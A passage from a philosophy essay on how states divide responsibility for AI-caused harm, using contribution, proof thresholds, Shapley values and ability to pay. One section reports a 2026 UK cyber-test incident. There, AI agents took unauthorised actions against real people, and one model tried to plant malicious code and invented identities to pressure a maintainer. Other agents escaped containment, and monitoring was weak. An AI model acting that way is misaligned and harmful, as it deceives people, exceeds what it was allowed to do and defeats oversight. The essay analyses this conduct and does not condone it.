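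Even so, the link between the Netherlands and the affected hospitals is weak. Barry's example of enabling is a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its people. Barry considers it particularly bad to knowingly supply the means of harm. But advanced chips also run weather forecasts and medical research, and a company that sells a lithography machine can't know everything its customers' chips will be used to build. This is close to Miller's case of the very indirect link. The link would be much stronger if the Dutch government approved an export after learning that the buyer was preparing an attack.

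Computing power is a rough guide to which states could be building dangerous systems. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. But these figures show where the computers are, not who controls them. If an American company trains its model in a rented data centre abroad, the host country has supplied the computing power, but the company has built the system. A state's share of computing power also doesn't measure its share of the danger, since a careless developer with a modest data centre may create more risk than a careful one with a huge one.

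Open-weight models raise the question of what a state owes for harm it permitted. A company that publishes such a model enables attacks by anyone who downloads it and removes its safeguards. The company can foresee that some people will do this, even though it won't know who they are. A government that could have stopped the release but didn't has allowed the harm. If it also paid for the model's development, or repealed a law that would have stopped the release, it has contributed to the harm as well.

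A state's responsibility for what its companies do is partly a legal matter. Marques notes that the acts of a state's own organs, such as its armed forces, count as the state's acts even when officials exceed their authority. A private company's acts don't automatically count as the state's. Miller considers a broader view, on which a government that lets a factory emit sulphur dioxide is responsible for the pollution because it happened within its borders. This view may be too sweeping for small businesses that no government could watch closely, but frontier developers are few, large and well known. It seems best to look at what the state itself did, including what it funded, licensed, ordered or failed to regulate. Failing to regulate is a way of allowing harm, but a home state has legal powers over the company that other states lack, so it has a stronger duty than they do to step in.

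### How much proof is enough?

Suppose the wards fail and the builder state denies that its company's system caused the failure. The records are incomplete, and investigators put the chance that it did at 30%. If the patients had to prove this beyond reasonable doubt, they would get nothing.

Any standard of proof will lead to some mistakes. As De Smet and colleagues explain, a weak standard can result in an innocent party being held responsible, while a strict one can result in a party that did contribute being cleared. Criminal courts are strict because punishing the innocent is terrible. But when victims are in severe need and the question is who should help them, Barry would rather err in the victims' favour. Even those who only suspect that they may have contributed substantially should try to help.

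The argument for a lower threshold depends on who can less afford to lose the money, since the sum is the same whichever mistake is made. Let *p* be the chance that the state contributed, *a* the harm of charging it wrongly, and *b* the harm of clearing it wrongly. Charging the state does less expected harm than clearing it when (1 − *p*) × *a* is smaller than *p* × *b*, which is the case when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If going without the money would hurt the patients nine times as much as paying it would hurt the state, the threshold falls to 10%, and a 30% chance is more than enough.

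This explains why Barry limits the rule to people in severe need. De Smet and colleagues quote Barry as calling it implausible for criminal trials and probably for most civil cases. The rule would not help a rich hospital chain recover lost profits. It also protects people in severe need when they are the accused, so a very poor country that hosted a data centre could get the benefit of the doubt.

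Other writers have argued for taking uncertainty into account in similar ways. Stratton (2019) criticises Australian courts for applying a fixed standard of proof, which can't deal properly with improbable but grave consequences, and thinks a variable standard would solve some of the problems. MacAskill, in *International justice and uncertainty*, considers people who are unsure both what causes extreme poverty and how much they owe the poor, and argues that decision theory strengthens the case for redistribution from at least some rich countries. A state that was unsure whether enabling harm creates a debt could reason in the same way.

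A low threshold can burden innocent states. Suppose that one of five states caused the failure and that each is equally likely to have done so. With a threshold of 10%, all five would owe a remedy. If each paid a fifth of the bill, the patients would get everything they were due, but four fifths of the money would come from states that had not caused the failure. Those states have a stronger complaint than the dog's owner because they lack even the connection that ownership provides.

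Barry could reply that a duty to help is not a punishment and need not imply blame. A suspected state could start with steps that burden it little, such as sending engineers and opening its company's records, which the patients can't get at themselves. If a state could easily clear itself by opening the records and refused, others might reasonably suspect that it caused the harm. They could be wrong, because a government might also refuse in order to protect military secrets. Barry's rule is therefore more convincing for urgent help than for full compensation, which can wait until investigators know more.

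The engineers would need to know the cause even if nobody cared about blame. In *Taking responsibility responsibly*, Erck criticises Miller's remark in the 2001 article that it isn't hard to see what would be needed to remedy severe deprivation. Erck is writing about social injustice, where a remedy can fail or do damage if people misunderstand what is causing the problem. Similarly, engineers who restart the wards without finding the fault may see them fail again the next day. A suspected state's first contribution might well be to help find out what happened.

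### A British test of an American model

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within a British government department, was testing how well seven AI models could break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the 122 runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, built by the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

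If the reviewer had accepted the code and hospitals in a third country had used the software, Britain would have had the closest causal link to the failure. AISI, a British state body, started the agent, deliberately gave it access to the internet and switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Starting the agent resembles pushing the cart, and switching off the filters resembles taking away the rock. AISI accepts that its choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Because AISI is part of the government, nobody would have to work out how far Britain answers for a private company.

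It is less clear how much blame Britain would have deserved. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, though staff then stopped the runs within an hour.

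Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on this and other incidents. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, and earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had been accidentally connected to the internet. Martin considers the lack of monitoring the common failure: "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI (2026) itself later wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Any state that now runs a similar test without such protections has much less excuse.

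The United States is connected to the incident mainly through Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The model's training therefore seems to have contributed to the problem, along with the test's design, though the researchers found similar results with other companies' models. None of these accounts describes the American government as taking part in the test. If the government merely left Anthropic free to build the model and share it with AISI, it allowed the danger and would owe less than Britain.

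Proof would have been easy here because AISI kept transcripts and published what it found. A secretive agency might have left the hospitals with strange code and no idea who had sent it. This counts in favour of Barry's lower standard, since a very strict one would hold only states that keep good records responsible.

AISI also did some of what the contribution principle would require. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left on the platform, and it contacted other people and organisations they had affected. It is now adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring to its tests. Jubb's worry about deterring people from valuable work applies here, because tests like this one can reveal dangers before they reach a hospital, and a state that faced ruinous bills for every failed test might stop testing. But live monitoring would have cost little compared with a disabled hospital,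 so Britain would have had only a weak objection to paying for harm that monitoring could have prevented.

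## How should responsibility be divided when several states race?

In the British test, one state started the agents, so any harm would have been traced first to that state. Responsibility is harder to divide when states race. Suppose states A and B each hurry to build the most capable AI system, and their haste endangers the hospitals of a country that isn't building one. Under the contribution principle, both must pay for their part in the danger, and neither can plead that it didn't know about it. But each can argue that the other would have endangered the hospitals anyway.

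### Two fires and a parked car

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's action. *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this test appeals to us because we care whether someone made a difference. The test fails when several causes overlap.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss standard examples from American law. In one, two campers each leave a campfire burning, and the fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire would have destroyed it alone, so under the but-for test neither camper caused the loss. In another, three people lean on a parked car and it rolls off a mountain. Any two of them would have been enough to move it, so each can blame the other two.

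One possible repair is to describe the harm more precisely. Without Vincenzo's fire, the lodge might have burned a little later and left different debris, so his fire was necessary for this exact destruction. Wright and Puppe (2016) reply that with enough detail, anything becomes a cause. For example, if the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury so described.

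The legal scholar Richard Wright's alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Rosaria's fire, the dry forest and the wind were together enough to destroy the lodge. The forest and the wind would not have been enough without her fire, so her fire was a cause. The set doesn't include Vincenzo's fire, so it doesn't matter that his would also have destroyed the lodge. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test, and that courts increasingly do when they learn of it.

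Every condition in the set must actually have been met. If Rosaria's fire had destroyed the lodge before Vincenzo's arrived, only hers would be a cause, because his would have had no lodge left to burn.

The NESS test identifies who contributed but not how much. Ferey and Dehez imagine a pond where the fish die once it contains 75 units of a chemical. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each. All three pass the NESS test, although the largest polluter seems more responsible. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) considers a score, adapted from a measure by Chockler and Halpern, that depends only on the size of the smallest responsible group a party belongs to. Each firm at the pond would score one half, because each belongs to a pair that could kill the fish. The paper objects, in a case with the same structure, that the score ignores one party's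 membership in both pairs.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does measure how much each party contributed. To calculate it, we list every order in which the firms could pollute the pond one at a time, and count how often each firm's chemicals bring the pond to the lethal level. With three firms there are six orders. The largest polluter brings the pond to that level in four of them, and each of the others does so in one. The largest therefore owes two thirds of the damage, and the others owe a sixth each.

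*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the same method to probabilities of harm, as an AI race requires. Here are two imaginary races with invented figures. In the first, the rivalry race, state A alone would create a 4% chance of disaster and state B alone 2%, but together they create 12% because each skips tests to keep up with the other. In the second, the overlap race, either state alone would create a 10% chance, and both together still create 10%, for example if the danger came from criminals who needed to steal only one system.

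| Percentage points of risk | Rivalry: A | Rivalry: B | Overlap: A | Overlap: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if A joins first | 4 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Added if B joins first | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley share (the average) | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| But-for charge | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the rivalry race, the but-for test assigns the two states a total of 18 percentage points of risk, although there are only 12. Six of the 12 exist only because both states are racing, and the test counts all six against each state. The Shapley value splits those six equally, so A is responsible for seven points (its own four plus three) and B for five (its own two plus three). If the disaster would cost $100 billion, A would pay $7 billion into a fund and B $5 billion, which together equal the expected loss. In the overlap race, neither state would pay anything into the fund under the but-for test.

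Other formulas could also divide the whole damage among the parties. Ferey and Dehez defend the Shapley value because it is the only rule that does so and meets three further conditions. A party that never adds any harm pays nothing. Parties that always add the same amount of harm pay the same. If the parties cause two separate harms, each owes the same total whether a court divides the bills separately or together.

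It may also make the parties more careful. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, show that under the but-for test everyone can end up careless. In the overlap race, if both states are careless, neither one's carelessness adds to the risk the other has already created, so neither has to pay and neither has a financial reason to start being careful. If both were careful, neither would want to change, because a state that was careless alone would owe everything. Lando and Schweizer find that both the NESS test and the Shapley value prevent the careless outcome when the parties act at the same time. Their model is about private parties, and governments may respond less to the prospect of having to pay.

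### The camel and the bridge

Because the Shapley value averages over every order in which the states could have joined the race, the state that started it doesn't bear a larger share for having gone first. In the climate lectures, Miller considers whether order should matter, using the example of ten travellers who foolishly hire a single camel to carry all their bags across a desert. The first bags cause no trouble, and the camel collapses when the ninth traveller adds hers. Miller thinks the early travellers are just as responsible as she is, because they could easily have predicted the collapse and she had no alternative but to add her bags.

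Miller denies that early emitters of greenhouse gases were in this position, because they could not have known that later generations would keep burning fossil fuels after learning of the danger.

Joseph Chan, who commented on the lecture, thinks climate change is more like the camel. In his example, two groups live beside a ravine with a fallen tree trunk across it. One regularly crosses the trunk to trade, while the other crosses only occasionally, to get medical help. When the second group starts trading too, it becomes clear that the trunk has weakened and needs replacing. Chan thinks the long-time traders should pay most of the cost.

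Miller replies that this assumes every crossing wore the trunk down a little and the two groups owned it jointly. If instead the trunk would have lasted indefinitely under the old traffic, and began to weaken only when the second group started trading, it would be natural to share the cost, perhaps according to how much each group expected to gain from a new bridge.

An AI race resembles the camel case more than the case of early emissions. Each government can see that its rival is building advanced AI, and can predict that its own progress will make the rival hurry. These governments also have less excuse than the ninth traveller, because they can slow down or negotiate.

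Chan's bridge applies, and the leader should owe something extra, if the leader's earlier work used up some of the time that everyone had to prepare, for example by releasing systems before anyone knew how to secure them. Miller's version of the bridge fits a leader that was moving slowly enough to be safe until a rival appeared. If neither state alone would have created any risk but together they create a 12% risk, the Shapley value assigns six percentage points to each. The leader may object that the newcomer spoiled a safe arrangement, but the newcomer can reply that it had just as much right to build AI.

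### "If we stop, they will build it anyway"

This defence rests on a prediction that may be wrong. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits argues that the course of AI isn't fixed, and points out that Americans changed course on children's use of smartphones after it had long seemed inevitable. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners because it fears that rivals would exploit its caution, even if all of them would prefer to put safety first. If two states each race because they expect the other to, each government is partly predicting the effects of its own behaviour.

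In the rivalry race, A's decision to stop would reduce the risk to the patients from 12% to 2%, even if B carried on. The defence that B would carry on anyway works better in the overlap race, where A's decision changes nothing. But B could use the same defence, and then neither government would be held responsible for the 10% risk they had created.

The law doesn't usually excuse someone because another person would have caused the harm anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when two culpable people each do enough to cause a harm, Anglo-American courts hold both liable. When one person's act causes the harm before the other's can, they hold the first person liable. Under the same rule, a state whose system disabled the wards could not escape liability by showing that a rival's system would have done so a month later.

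Wright (2011), in *Blaming the Scots for the common law's factual causation follies*, does support limiting liability when innocent causes would have produced the same harm anyway. The state might owe less for the hospital's computers if a flood had been about to destroy them, but a rival's reckless AI project is not an innocent cause.

Someone can be responsible for a harm even if the victim would otherwise have suffered the same harm from someone else. Tadros (2020) gives an example in *Distributing Responsibility*. A teacher seats seven-year-old Billy next to Jack, who becomes his best friend and a bad influence. When they are 20, Jack persuades Billy to assault a man called Jeff. If the teacher had put Bobby in that seat, Bobby would have committed the assault instead. Jeff would have been assaulted either way, but Billy is still responsible for what he did. Tadros adds that Billy's parents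 have reason to wish, for his sake, that he hadn't done it. Similarly, citizens have reason to want their own state not to be the one that disables the wards, even if another state would have done it.

A government that is more careful than its rival can make a better argument. Suppose B alone would create a 10% risk and A alone 4%, but the two together create 8%, because A develops safety methods that B adopts. A adds four percentage points if it joins first and removes two if it joins second. Its Shapley share is the average of these, one point, and B's is seven. But A would need good evidence that its participation makes the world safer, and much of that evidence will come from people who want to build the system. B's government may also sincerely believe that its own project makes the world safer.

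### Does an offer to stop reduce what a state owes?

Jubb thinks that contribution is a poor basis for liability when people's actions depend on one another, as those of racing states do. Suppose state A offers to stop if state B does, and B refuses. A then has a stronger objection to paying than B does, because stopping alone might leave A at the mercy of a hostile rival, while B could have ended the race by accepting the offer.

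But the patients gain nothing from an offer that B rejected, and A's project still endangers them. A reasonable compromise would leave A responsible for the risk it would create without a rival and make B responsible for all the risk that comes from the rivalry. In the rivalry race, A would then owe four points instead of seven, and B would owe eight instead of five. A's reduction should be smaller if it also skipped cheap tests, since B's refusal didn't force it to.

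It may be hard to tell whether the offer is sincere. A state that is ahead could propose a freeze that would make its lead permanent, and its rival would have good reason to refuse. An offer counts for more if it includes inspections of both sides and doesn't lock in either side's advantage.

States could also claim that agreement was impossible. In an example from *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), fishermen together bear full blame for an outcome, but a small group of them bears little if it can't coordinate well enough to change that outcome. Difficulty coordinating would be a good excuse for one of a thousand fishermen, but a weaker one for two or three governments that can negotiate directly.

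### What the arithmetic leaves open

Each state's share of responsibility depends on risk figures that nobody has. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event was 5%. A tenth of the respondents put it at 25% or higher.

States can divide a bill without agreeing on the total risk. If every figure in the rivalry race were five times too high, A and B would still pay in the ratio of seven to five. But they must agree on the projects' relative danger and on how much of the danger comes from the rivalry. If the combined risk were 8% instead of 12%, the ratio would be five to three. Friedman suggests a simpler method for companies. When a catastrophe costs more than the company responsible can pay, the other frontier companies would cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness, estimated from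 figures such as computing power and AI revenue. These figures are easier to measure than risk itself, though computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

The states would also have to agree on a baseline, because "without A" could mean that A builds nothing or that it builds carefully. Lando and Schweizer give an example in which two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units of pollution, but one emits 15 and the other 25. The damage is the square of the total, or 1,600. If the baseline is no pollution, the smaller polluter owes 600 under the Shapley value and the larger one owes 1,000. If the baseline is the permitted amounts, which would have caused 400 of damage, they owe 300 and 900, and the victims bear the remaining 400. The more careful of two racing states would probably prefer the second baseline, while the patients would prefer the first.

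Mu and Najib use a baseline that depends on what each party was able to do. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, one would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the other 40%. Mu and Najib assign 0.64 of the responsibility to the car that was more likely to stop and 0.24 to the other. They assign the remaining 0.12 to nobody, because it is the chance that both cars would have failed to stop even if they had braked. By this method, a state that could easily have made its AI system safe would owe more than one that would probably have failed if it had tried.

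The basic formula also leaves out fault. Suppose A and B both need chips from a third state and, with those chips, either could create the whole danger alone. Like the largest polluter at the pond, the supplier is part of every dangerous combination, so it would owe two thirds of the bill, and A and B would owe a sixth each. These shares would be the same even if A and B raced recklessly and the supplier had no idea what they were building.

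Ferey and Dehez (2016) account for fault in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* by giving the parties different weights, so that their shares reflect responsibility as well as causation. A low weight would greatly reduce what the unsuspecting supplier owed. A supplier that kept selling chips after learning about the danger should get a higher weight, but the formula can't determine how much higher.

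## Do capable states owe protection against dangers they did not create?

The third country in the hospital example has the engineers but had no part in building the AI system. Under the contribution principle, it has no special duty to the patients, however the racing states divide responsibility for the harm. But its engineers may be the only ones who can get the wards running this week, and few people would defend a government that kept them at home.

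If the third country has a duty, it is because of its capacity, which could mean being able to restart the wards or being able to afford it. The ability-to-pay principle concerns the second kind of capacity and is that those who can best bear the cost of a remedy should pay it.

### Being able to help

In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin (1985) argues that we owe special care to our families, friends and clients because they are particularly vulnerable to what we do. Many strangers are vulnerable to us in the same way, so we have duties to them too. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on the book, gives the example of an airline passenger who suddenly stops breathing. The passenger depends on a flight attendant who knows how to resuscitate people, and hardly at all on a philosopher who doesn't. The attendant did nothing to cause the emergency, but she has a special duty to help because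 of what Goodin calls "your special ability to help".

The patients are vulnerable both to the builder state, which could harm them, and to the third country, which could fail to help them. Goodin counts both, since people can be vulnerable to neglect as well as to attack. Miller also accepts that a duty can arise without earlier dealings between the parties. According to a review published by the Carnegie Council, Miller thinks rich nations may owe the global poor something simply because of their poverty.

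The essay on Goodin limits the duty to people who are actually under threat. A bystander must save a child who is struggling in a lake, but has no special duty to warn one walking along the shore. If the third country's engineers have found a serious fault in the system that runs the wards, the patients are already under threat, like the child in the lake, even though the wards are still working. The engineers may be the only people who know about the fault, and they should at least pass on a warning, which takes almost no effort.

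The patients' own government should normally act first. Goodin (1988), in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, argues that everyone has general duties to everyone else, and that we carry them out more effectively if each state looks after its own citizens. Teachers on a school trip divide the work in the same way, each looking after one class, but if a child has no teacher, the others can't ignore her. Goodin applies the same reasoning to refugees, whom no state protects. It seems to apply equally to patients whose government wants to protect them but has no one who understands the system.

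### What the polluter can't cover

A state's duty to send engineers doesn't settle whether it must also pay for them. In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) combines the "polluter pays" principle with one based on ability to pay. Caney argues that polluters should bear the cost of the climate change they cause, as long as this doesn't push them below a decent standard of living. The remaining costs, which Caney calls the Remainder, come from the emissions of earlier generations, natural changes in the climate, and emissions that poor people can't reasonably avoid. Caney holds that the rich should cover these costs, and that the richer they are, the more they should pay.

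AI could similarly cause losses that no one is responsible for, or that those responsible cannot reasonably cover. The company that published an open-weight model may have closed. Some of the hospitals' computers may have been about to fail anyway. A poor state that hosted a careless developer may be unable to pay without cutting its own health services.

A rich state could object that none of this is its fault. Caney replies that somebody who is not at fault will bear the cost whatever happens. If the rich don't pay, either the poor must pay or the victims bear the loss. Of these three groups, the rich have the weakest complaint, because they can pay and still live well.

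Caney also asks more of people whose wealth came from injustice. Suppose two people are equally rich, but only one acquired her wealth justly. Both can object that taxing them would slow economic growth or restrict their liberty, but only she can add that she is entitled to keep her wealth. Similarly, a state that grew rich by selling untested AI systems abroad would have a weaker claim to its money than one that grew rich by careful engineering.

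Caney argues that future generations' greater wealth is no reason to leave them the cost of protection against climate change, because prevention now costs less than repair later and it is wrong to let people suffer injuries on the plan of compensating them afterwards. The same question arises for AI, which many people expect to make the world much richer.

### Effectiveness and cost

A state's capacity depends on both how much it can do and how easily it can bear the burden of doing it, and a state may be strong in one respect but weak in the other. Miller's frightened swimmer, for example, had the strength for the rescue but would have suffered more than the others in making it.

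A rich oil exporter with few AI specialists could easily pay for every repair in the hospitals, but its own technicians might make the fault worse. The Netherlands is in nearly the opposite position. Its government decides whether ASML may export its most advanced chipmaking machines, so it could do more than most large states to slow a reckless developer. But if it blocked the exports, this small country would lose the sales, and the buyer's government might retaliate.

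The solution is often for one state to act and another to pay. The oil exporter could hire the third country's engineers, or cover part of what the Dutch lose. This also removes much of the disagreement between Miller and Ballivian over whether cost affects capacity. In one of Ballivian's cases, two people can rescue a drowning child equally well, but one is wearing a swimsuit and the other work clothes that the water will ruin. Ballivian thinks their obligations are equally strong, while Miller's view suggests that the one in the swimsuit should go. If someone else will buy new clothes, it hardly matters whether Miller or Ballivian is right.

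Some burdens cannot be transferred to other states. No payment could compensate a small state for a military attack by a powerful neighbour whose chip supply it had cut off. In such a case, Miller is right that the burden must count when we decide who should act, and other states may owe the state that acts protection as well as money.

### Who can protect whom in 2026

Four capacities matter most for AI, and different states and companies hold them.

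| Capacity | Main holders | Possible use for the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Rich states and the largest technology companies | Paying for repairs and backup systems |
| Technical skill | AI companies, mostly American and Chinese, and a few public bodies such as Britain's AISI | Finding the fault and securing the networks |
| Control of supply | The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands for chips; American companies for much of the world's cloud computing | Cutting off a reckless developer |
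| Power to regulate | The United States and China over their own developers; the European Union over companies that sell there | Ordering tests or blocking a release |

Companies hold much of the money and skill in AI. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations body for trade and development, estimates that industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while American government agencies outside the Department of Defense spent $1.5 billion. Between 2004 and 2020, the share of new North American PhDs in AI-related fields who went to work in industry rose from 21% to 70%. Three American companies, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, control more than two thirds of the global cloud market.

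A government may therefore have to hire, tax or command a company before it can help anyone. This doesn't excuse the government, because it can still do these things and the affected country can't. Caney would also place duties directly on the companies, because the ability-to-pay principle applies to any entity that can own wealth.

Most countries have some money but little of the other capacities. UNCTAD notes that large countries can try to regulate the big AI companies, while smaller and poorer ones often lack the institutions and economic strength to do so. The companies also have less reason to cooperate with a small market. UNCTAD counts 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that belong to none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. On Goodin's argument, these countries have a stronger claim on the few states that can control the developers because they depend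 on choices they can't influence.

### Best-shot and weakest-link protection

Protection against a disaster that could spread everywhere is a global public good. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefit, and one country's safety doesn't use up another's. Each government is therefore tempted to let others do the work. The fair way to divide that work depends on how the efforts of different states combine.

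With "best-shot" protection, such as developing a new antibiotic, the most successful effort protects everyone. If one country has much better laboratories than the rest, it makes sense for the others to send it money and researchers, because unfinished drugs elsewhere don't cure anyone. With "weakest-link" protection, the least successful effort sets the level of safety for everyone. For example, companies sell custom-made DNA by mail order, and governments can check the orders for dangerous sequences. If one country doesn't check, someone can order the ingredients of a deadly virus there, and the disease can spread to the rest.

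A reliable method of finding hidden faults in an AI system before its release would be best-shot protection, because once one team had published it, every developer and hospital could use it. The states with the strongest researchers should therefore do the work, and rich states without such researchers should help to pay for it. Funding more than one team would be sensible, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed.

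A country still needs local skill after someone else has found a fix. UNCTAD describes how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Microsoft systems in July 2024. The company could work out the repair once for everyone, but technicians had to apply it to many of the machines by hand. A country with few technicians would wait longer, so the third country may have a duty to send technicians as well as publish the fix.

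Stopping the release of a dangerous open-weight model is weakest-link protection, because people anywhere can copy the model once it is online. Suppose criminals try to publish such a model in ten countries. Nine of the governments each have a 99% chance of stopping them, and the tenth has a 50% chance. If these chances are independent, there is about a 46% chance that all ten attempts fail. Raising the nine governments' chances to 100% would increase this only to 50%, while raising the tenth government's chance to 90% instead would increase it to 82%.

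Every state where such a release could happen should therefore police its own territory, and the capable states should direct any additional money to the weakest one. If that state is poor, it can fairly ask for the money and training before it acts. Miller makes a similar point about China in 2008, arguing that a country still fighting poverty could reasonably make its compliance with a climate agreement depend on receiving the help the agreement promised. A rich state that refused to act until everyone else did would have no such justification, although Miller allows it to bluff if that would persuade others to join.

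### Equal sacrifice

Once states know what needs doing, they have to divide the burden. Miller starts from the slogan "From each according to his abilities, to each according to his needs" and, for climate change, turns it into a principle of equal sacrifice with a poverty threshold.

The threshold separates societies with endemic poverty from the rest. Poverty is endemic when a society's whole economy is too small to give all its members a minimally decent life. A rich country with pockets of poverty is above the threshold, because it could deal with them through redistribution. Societies below the threshold need not cut their emissions, and may increase them to escape poverty, but they should use the cleanest technology available. Societies above it share the cost of cutting emissions so that each forgoes the same amount of economic growth per person.

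Suppose making AI safe enough costs $6 billion a year, and the two states above the threshold are A, with 50 million people, and B, with 10 million. Each person's share is $100, so A owes $5 billion and B owes $1 billion. If A loses $4 billion by delaying an unsafe system, that loss counts toward its share, and it owes another $1 billion. A poor country with vulnerable hospitals owes nothing, though it should choose the safer of two AI systems if they cost about the same.

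Miller would count only the cost of the cheapest way to reach the target, so a government couldn't reduce its payment by choosing an extravagant safety programme. Because governments would be tempted to exaggerate their difficulties, Miller proposes that an independent body estimate what each state could have done, and hopes that governments will be more honest in the plans they publish for their own citizens.

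The principle looks too generous to A if A is building the dangerous system. A housemate who stops playing roulette with a gun can't claim the lost entertainment as a contribution to safety. Similarly, A could have made the $4 billion only by endangering foreigners, so giving it up shouldn't count as a contribution. Miller faces a related problem, because heavy emitters could end up with larger allowances than countries that never polluted much. He replies that the aim is to stop harmful warming, and that equal emissions don't matter in themselves.

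This reply is less convincing for AI, where one state may be creating nearly all the danger. But one of Miller's suggestions about past emissions would help. Heavy emitters would pay for the damage from their recent emissions, and equal sacrifice would apply only to the cost of future cuts. For AI, A could bear the whole $4 billion as the builder, and the two states could share only the other $2 billion, which pays for securing networks and for research that everyone can use. Each person would then owe about $33, so A would pay roughly $1.7 billion on top of the $4 billion, and B would pay $0.3 billion.

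Miller and Caney disagree about whether the richest states should pay more per person. If the average income is $80,000 in A and $20,000 in B, a payment of $100 per person takes 0.125% of income in A and 0.5% in B. Miller doubts that this makes the sacrifice unequal, because income has little effect on happiness once a society is comfortable, and the payments only slow the growth of incomes. Miller adds that a society may feel it has earned its wealth. Miller does suggest that payments could rise gradually for countries just above the poverty threshold, but Caney thinks the duty should keep rising with wealth.

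For payments as small as these, Miller's simpler rule may be good enough. If protection cost a tenth of national income, Caney's would be fairer, because a family of modest means that loses a tenth of its income gives up more necessities than a rich family does. Income may not be the best measure of a state's ability to pay. For climate mitigation, Moellendorf (2020) would use the state's level of human development, which usually includes health and schooling. This would spare a country that earns a lot from mining but whose people still die young.

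### Does capacity put the burden on the wrong state?

If capable states must help, the builder state may hope to avoid any duty of its own. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's connection theory can leave a state with no remedial duty even when it is causally and morally responsible for the suffering. This could happen if we looked for a single responsible state and capacity was the strongest link. It need not happen if states can share the duty, with the third country owing engineers and the builder owing money.

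A second complaint comes from the third country, which spent twenty years training engineers while an equally rich neighbour spent the money on stadiums. When the wards fail, everyone asks the third country for help, so it seems to be penalised for its prudence. A government that expects this might even decide to train fewer engineers.

Requiring equal sacrifice answers part of this complaint, because the neighbour would have to pay its share of the engineers' wages. Miller's way of measuring costs also gives some credit for past effort. A country that has already invested heavily in renewable energy will find further emissions cuts expensive, so it would make fewer of them for an equal sacrifice. The third country could likewise count the salaries of the people it lends, though not the whole cost of their education, since it trained them mainly for its own benefit. Because of that benefit,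 few governments would stop training engineers to avoid an occasional request for help.

The third country still has to give up something for a problem that others caused. Caney compares this to being at a table with someone who suddenly falls seriously ill. You should help if you are well placed to do so, even though you didn't cause the illness. Caney suspects that people resist such duties mainly because they fear the demands will have no limit, and Caney would therefore set one. Lending forty engineers for a month seems to be within any reasonable limit, but lending so many that the third country's own hospitals became unsafe would not be.

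The most practical worry is that rescue encourages recklessness. Suppose that skipping a month of tests saves the builder state $50 million but creates a one in two chance of a failure that costs $200 million to repair. If other states always repair the wards for free, the builder profits by skipping the tests. If they bill the builder for the repairs, skipping the tests saves it $50 million at an expected cost of $100 million, so a sensible government will order the tests. Refusing to help would also give the builder a reason to test, but patients would suffer if the wards failed.

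The country with the hospitals could also become careless if it expects others to rescue it. It seems fair for it to pay for part of the repairs if it could easily have afforded backup systems. Otherwise, capable states do better to help it buy them in advance.

### If the state that caused the danger refuses to act

All of this assumes that the builder does its share when asked. If it refuses, the other states must decide whether to do its share as well as their own. Philosophers call doing the extra share "taking up the slack".

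*Taking up the slack* (Miller 2013) describes the general problem in which several agents could together prevent a harm and each knows its fair share, but some don't do theirs. For example, countries may agree on quotas that would save a fish stock, but some then exceed them. In the climate lectures, Miller considers three options for the countries willing to comply: doing more than their share to make up the difference, doing less so that they match the average, or doing exactly their share.

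Miller argues that each country should do its own share, even when others do not do theirs. He rejects doing less because if every country cut back to the average, the average would fall until they all did as little as the worst. A country that does less than its share is also responsible for some of the harm. He rejects doing more because it is unfair to the countries that comply and rewards the ones that don't, which may then do even less. He allows an exception when a disaster is close and only extra effort can prevent it.

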